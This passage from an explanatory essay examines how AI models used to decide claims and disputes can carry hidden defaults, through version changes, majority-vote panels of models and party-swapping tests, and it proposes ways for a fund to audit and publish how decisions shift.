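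- If a term in the fund's rules is unclear, the AI refers it to the fund's legal officer and does not interpret it.

The third line is only an example, and a fund with different error costs might choose the opposite result. The first two lines would have mattered most in the card dispute.

Nobody has shown that a text like this would have made the two versions of Claude decide more alike. A direct test would rerun the 99 Lemon disputes with the burden of proof stated in one sentence, and then with the burden reversed. If the versions still differed by nine customer wins, the written rule would have failed. Xu's fact-checking experiments give some reason for optimism, since the wording of the prompt affected the results more than the choice of model did.

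Ordinary software can apply the third line, and it will keep applying it the same way when the AI company releases a new model, but the estimate it receives may change. If the old model put the worker's claim at 0.50 and the new one puts it at 0.44, he loses even though the rule is the same. So the fund has to check the estimates as well as the rule's wording.

### Naming the model and version

Wolters Kluwer's article proposes borrowing three practices from arbitration. Institutions would keep lists of approved models, the record of each case would name the model and version, and a party could object to a model known to favor one side. The aim is to stop companies from choosing a default by choosing a model. A company that knows one version usually rules for it has an incentive to write that version into its contracts, where few customers would notice.

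Knowing the version number would not help the worker much, though, unless he also knew how that version decides claims like his. The fund could keep a fixed set of old files, test each new version on them before using it, and publish how many results changed in each direction. An agreement rate alone would not be enough, because it does not show which side the changes favour. The two versions of Claude agreed 88.9 per cent of the time, but in 1,000 similar disputes customers would win about 141 under the older version and 51 under the newer one.

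The fund could also promise to keep using one version. That would protect workers from sudden changes until the supplier withdrew that version, but it would also delay improvements. If the fund switches, it could run pending claims through both versions and have a person review any that get different results.

### Panels of models

The article's most ambitious proposal is to replace the single model with a panel, perhaps of dozens, because models are much cheaper than human arbitrators. The authors compare this to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case. They have not tested a panel, but they expect it to average out its members' leanings, and they ask whether a large one might make it unnecessary to let parties challenge a model.

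A panel of models helps if its members lean in different directions or make unrelated mistakes. If they share a leaning, a majority vote strengthens it. For example, if each of three models independently has a 0.4 chance of favouring the worker when the evidence is balanced, the chance that the majority favours the worker is about 0.35.

| Models on the panel | Chance that the majority favours the worker |
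|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

With 101 models voting, a modest leaning against workers has become an almost fixed rule that workers lose. No one wrote that rule, and people might mistake the large majority for strong evidence about the disease.

The Lemon figures are consistent with this. If ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude had decided by majority as a panel, customers would have won between four and seven of the 99 disputes, depending on which three disputes ChatGPT decided in their favour. Opus 4.7 alone decided 14 in their favour. Whoever chooses the members of a panel may therefore choose the default, just as a company does when it picks a single model. Drawing the members at random from an approved list would stop a party from picking models that favour it, but someone would still have to decide which models to approve.

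Panels of models may be more useful for flagging problem cases than for deciding them. ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 must have disagreed on at least 11 of the disputes and at most 17. The fund could check whether the models assessed the evidence differently in these cases or applied different burdens of proof. If a rule was unclear, the fund could then fix it instead of outvoting the model whose answer exposed the problem.

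### Swapping the parties

The fund can also look for a hidden default by swapping the parties' positions. Suppose a worker inhaled dust at two mines, and each mine has a sound report from an expert who blames the other mine. Two test files contain the same expert evidence, but in the first the northern mine has paid the worker and wants its money back from the southern mine, while in the second the southern mine has paid and is claiming from the northern one.

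If the northern mine wins both times, the AI probably rated its evidence as stronger, though an irrelevant detail such as the mine's name may have affected the decision. If the claiming mine loses both times, the AI is applying a default against claimants, and if it wins both times, the default favours them. The fund can then compare the result with its written rule.

Lemon's 94 wins under Opus 4.8 do not by themselves prove bias, because the test does not require both sides to win equally often. A burden of proof treats the parties differently on purpose, and one side may bring weaker cases.

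The worker's own file is harder to swap, because changing the names doesn't turn a report about smoking into one about dust. For claims like his, the fund can keep the evidence the same and reverse the rule it gives the AI. The table shows the results the fund should see when the two errors would be equally bad.

| Probability that work caused the disease | Told that workers lose ties | Told that workers win ties |
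|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | grant | grant |
| 0.5 | refuse | grant |
| 0.2 | refuse | refuse |

Only the middle row should change. If the AI refuses the claim at 0.5 under both instructions, it is ignoring the fund's rule or does not recognise the tie. If it refuses the claim at 0.8 when told that workers lose ties, it is demanding more proof than the fund requires, and a worker with good evidence would lose because of a rule meant only for ties.
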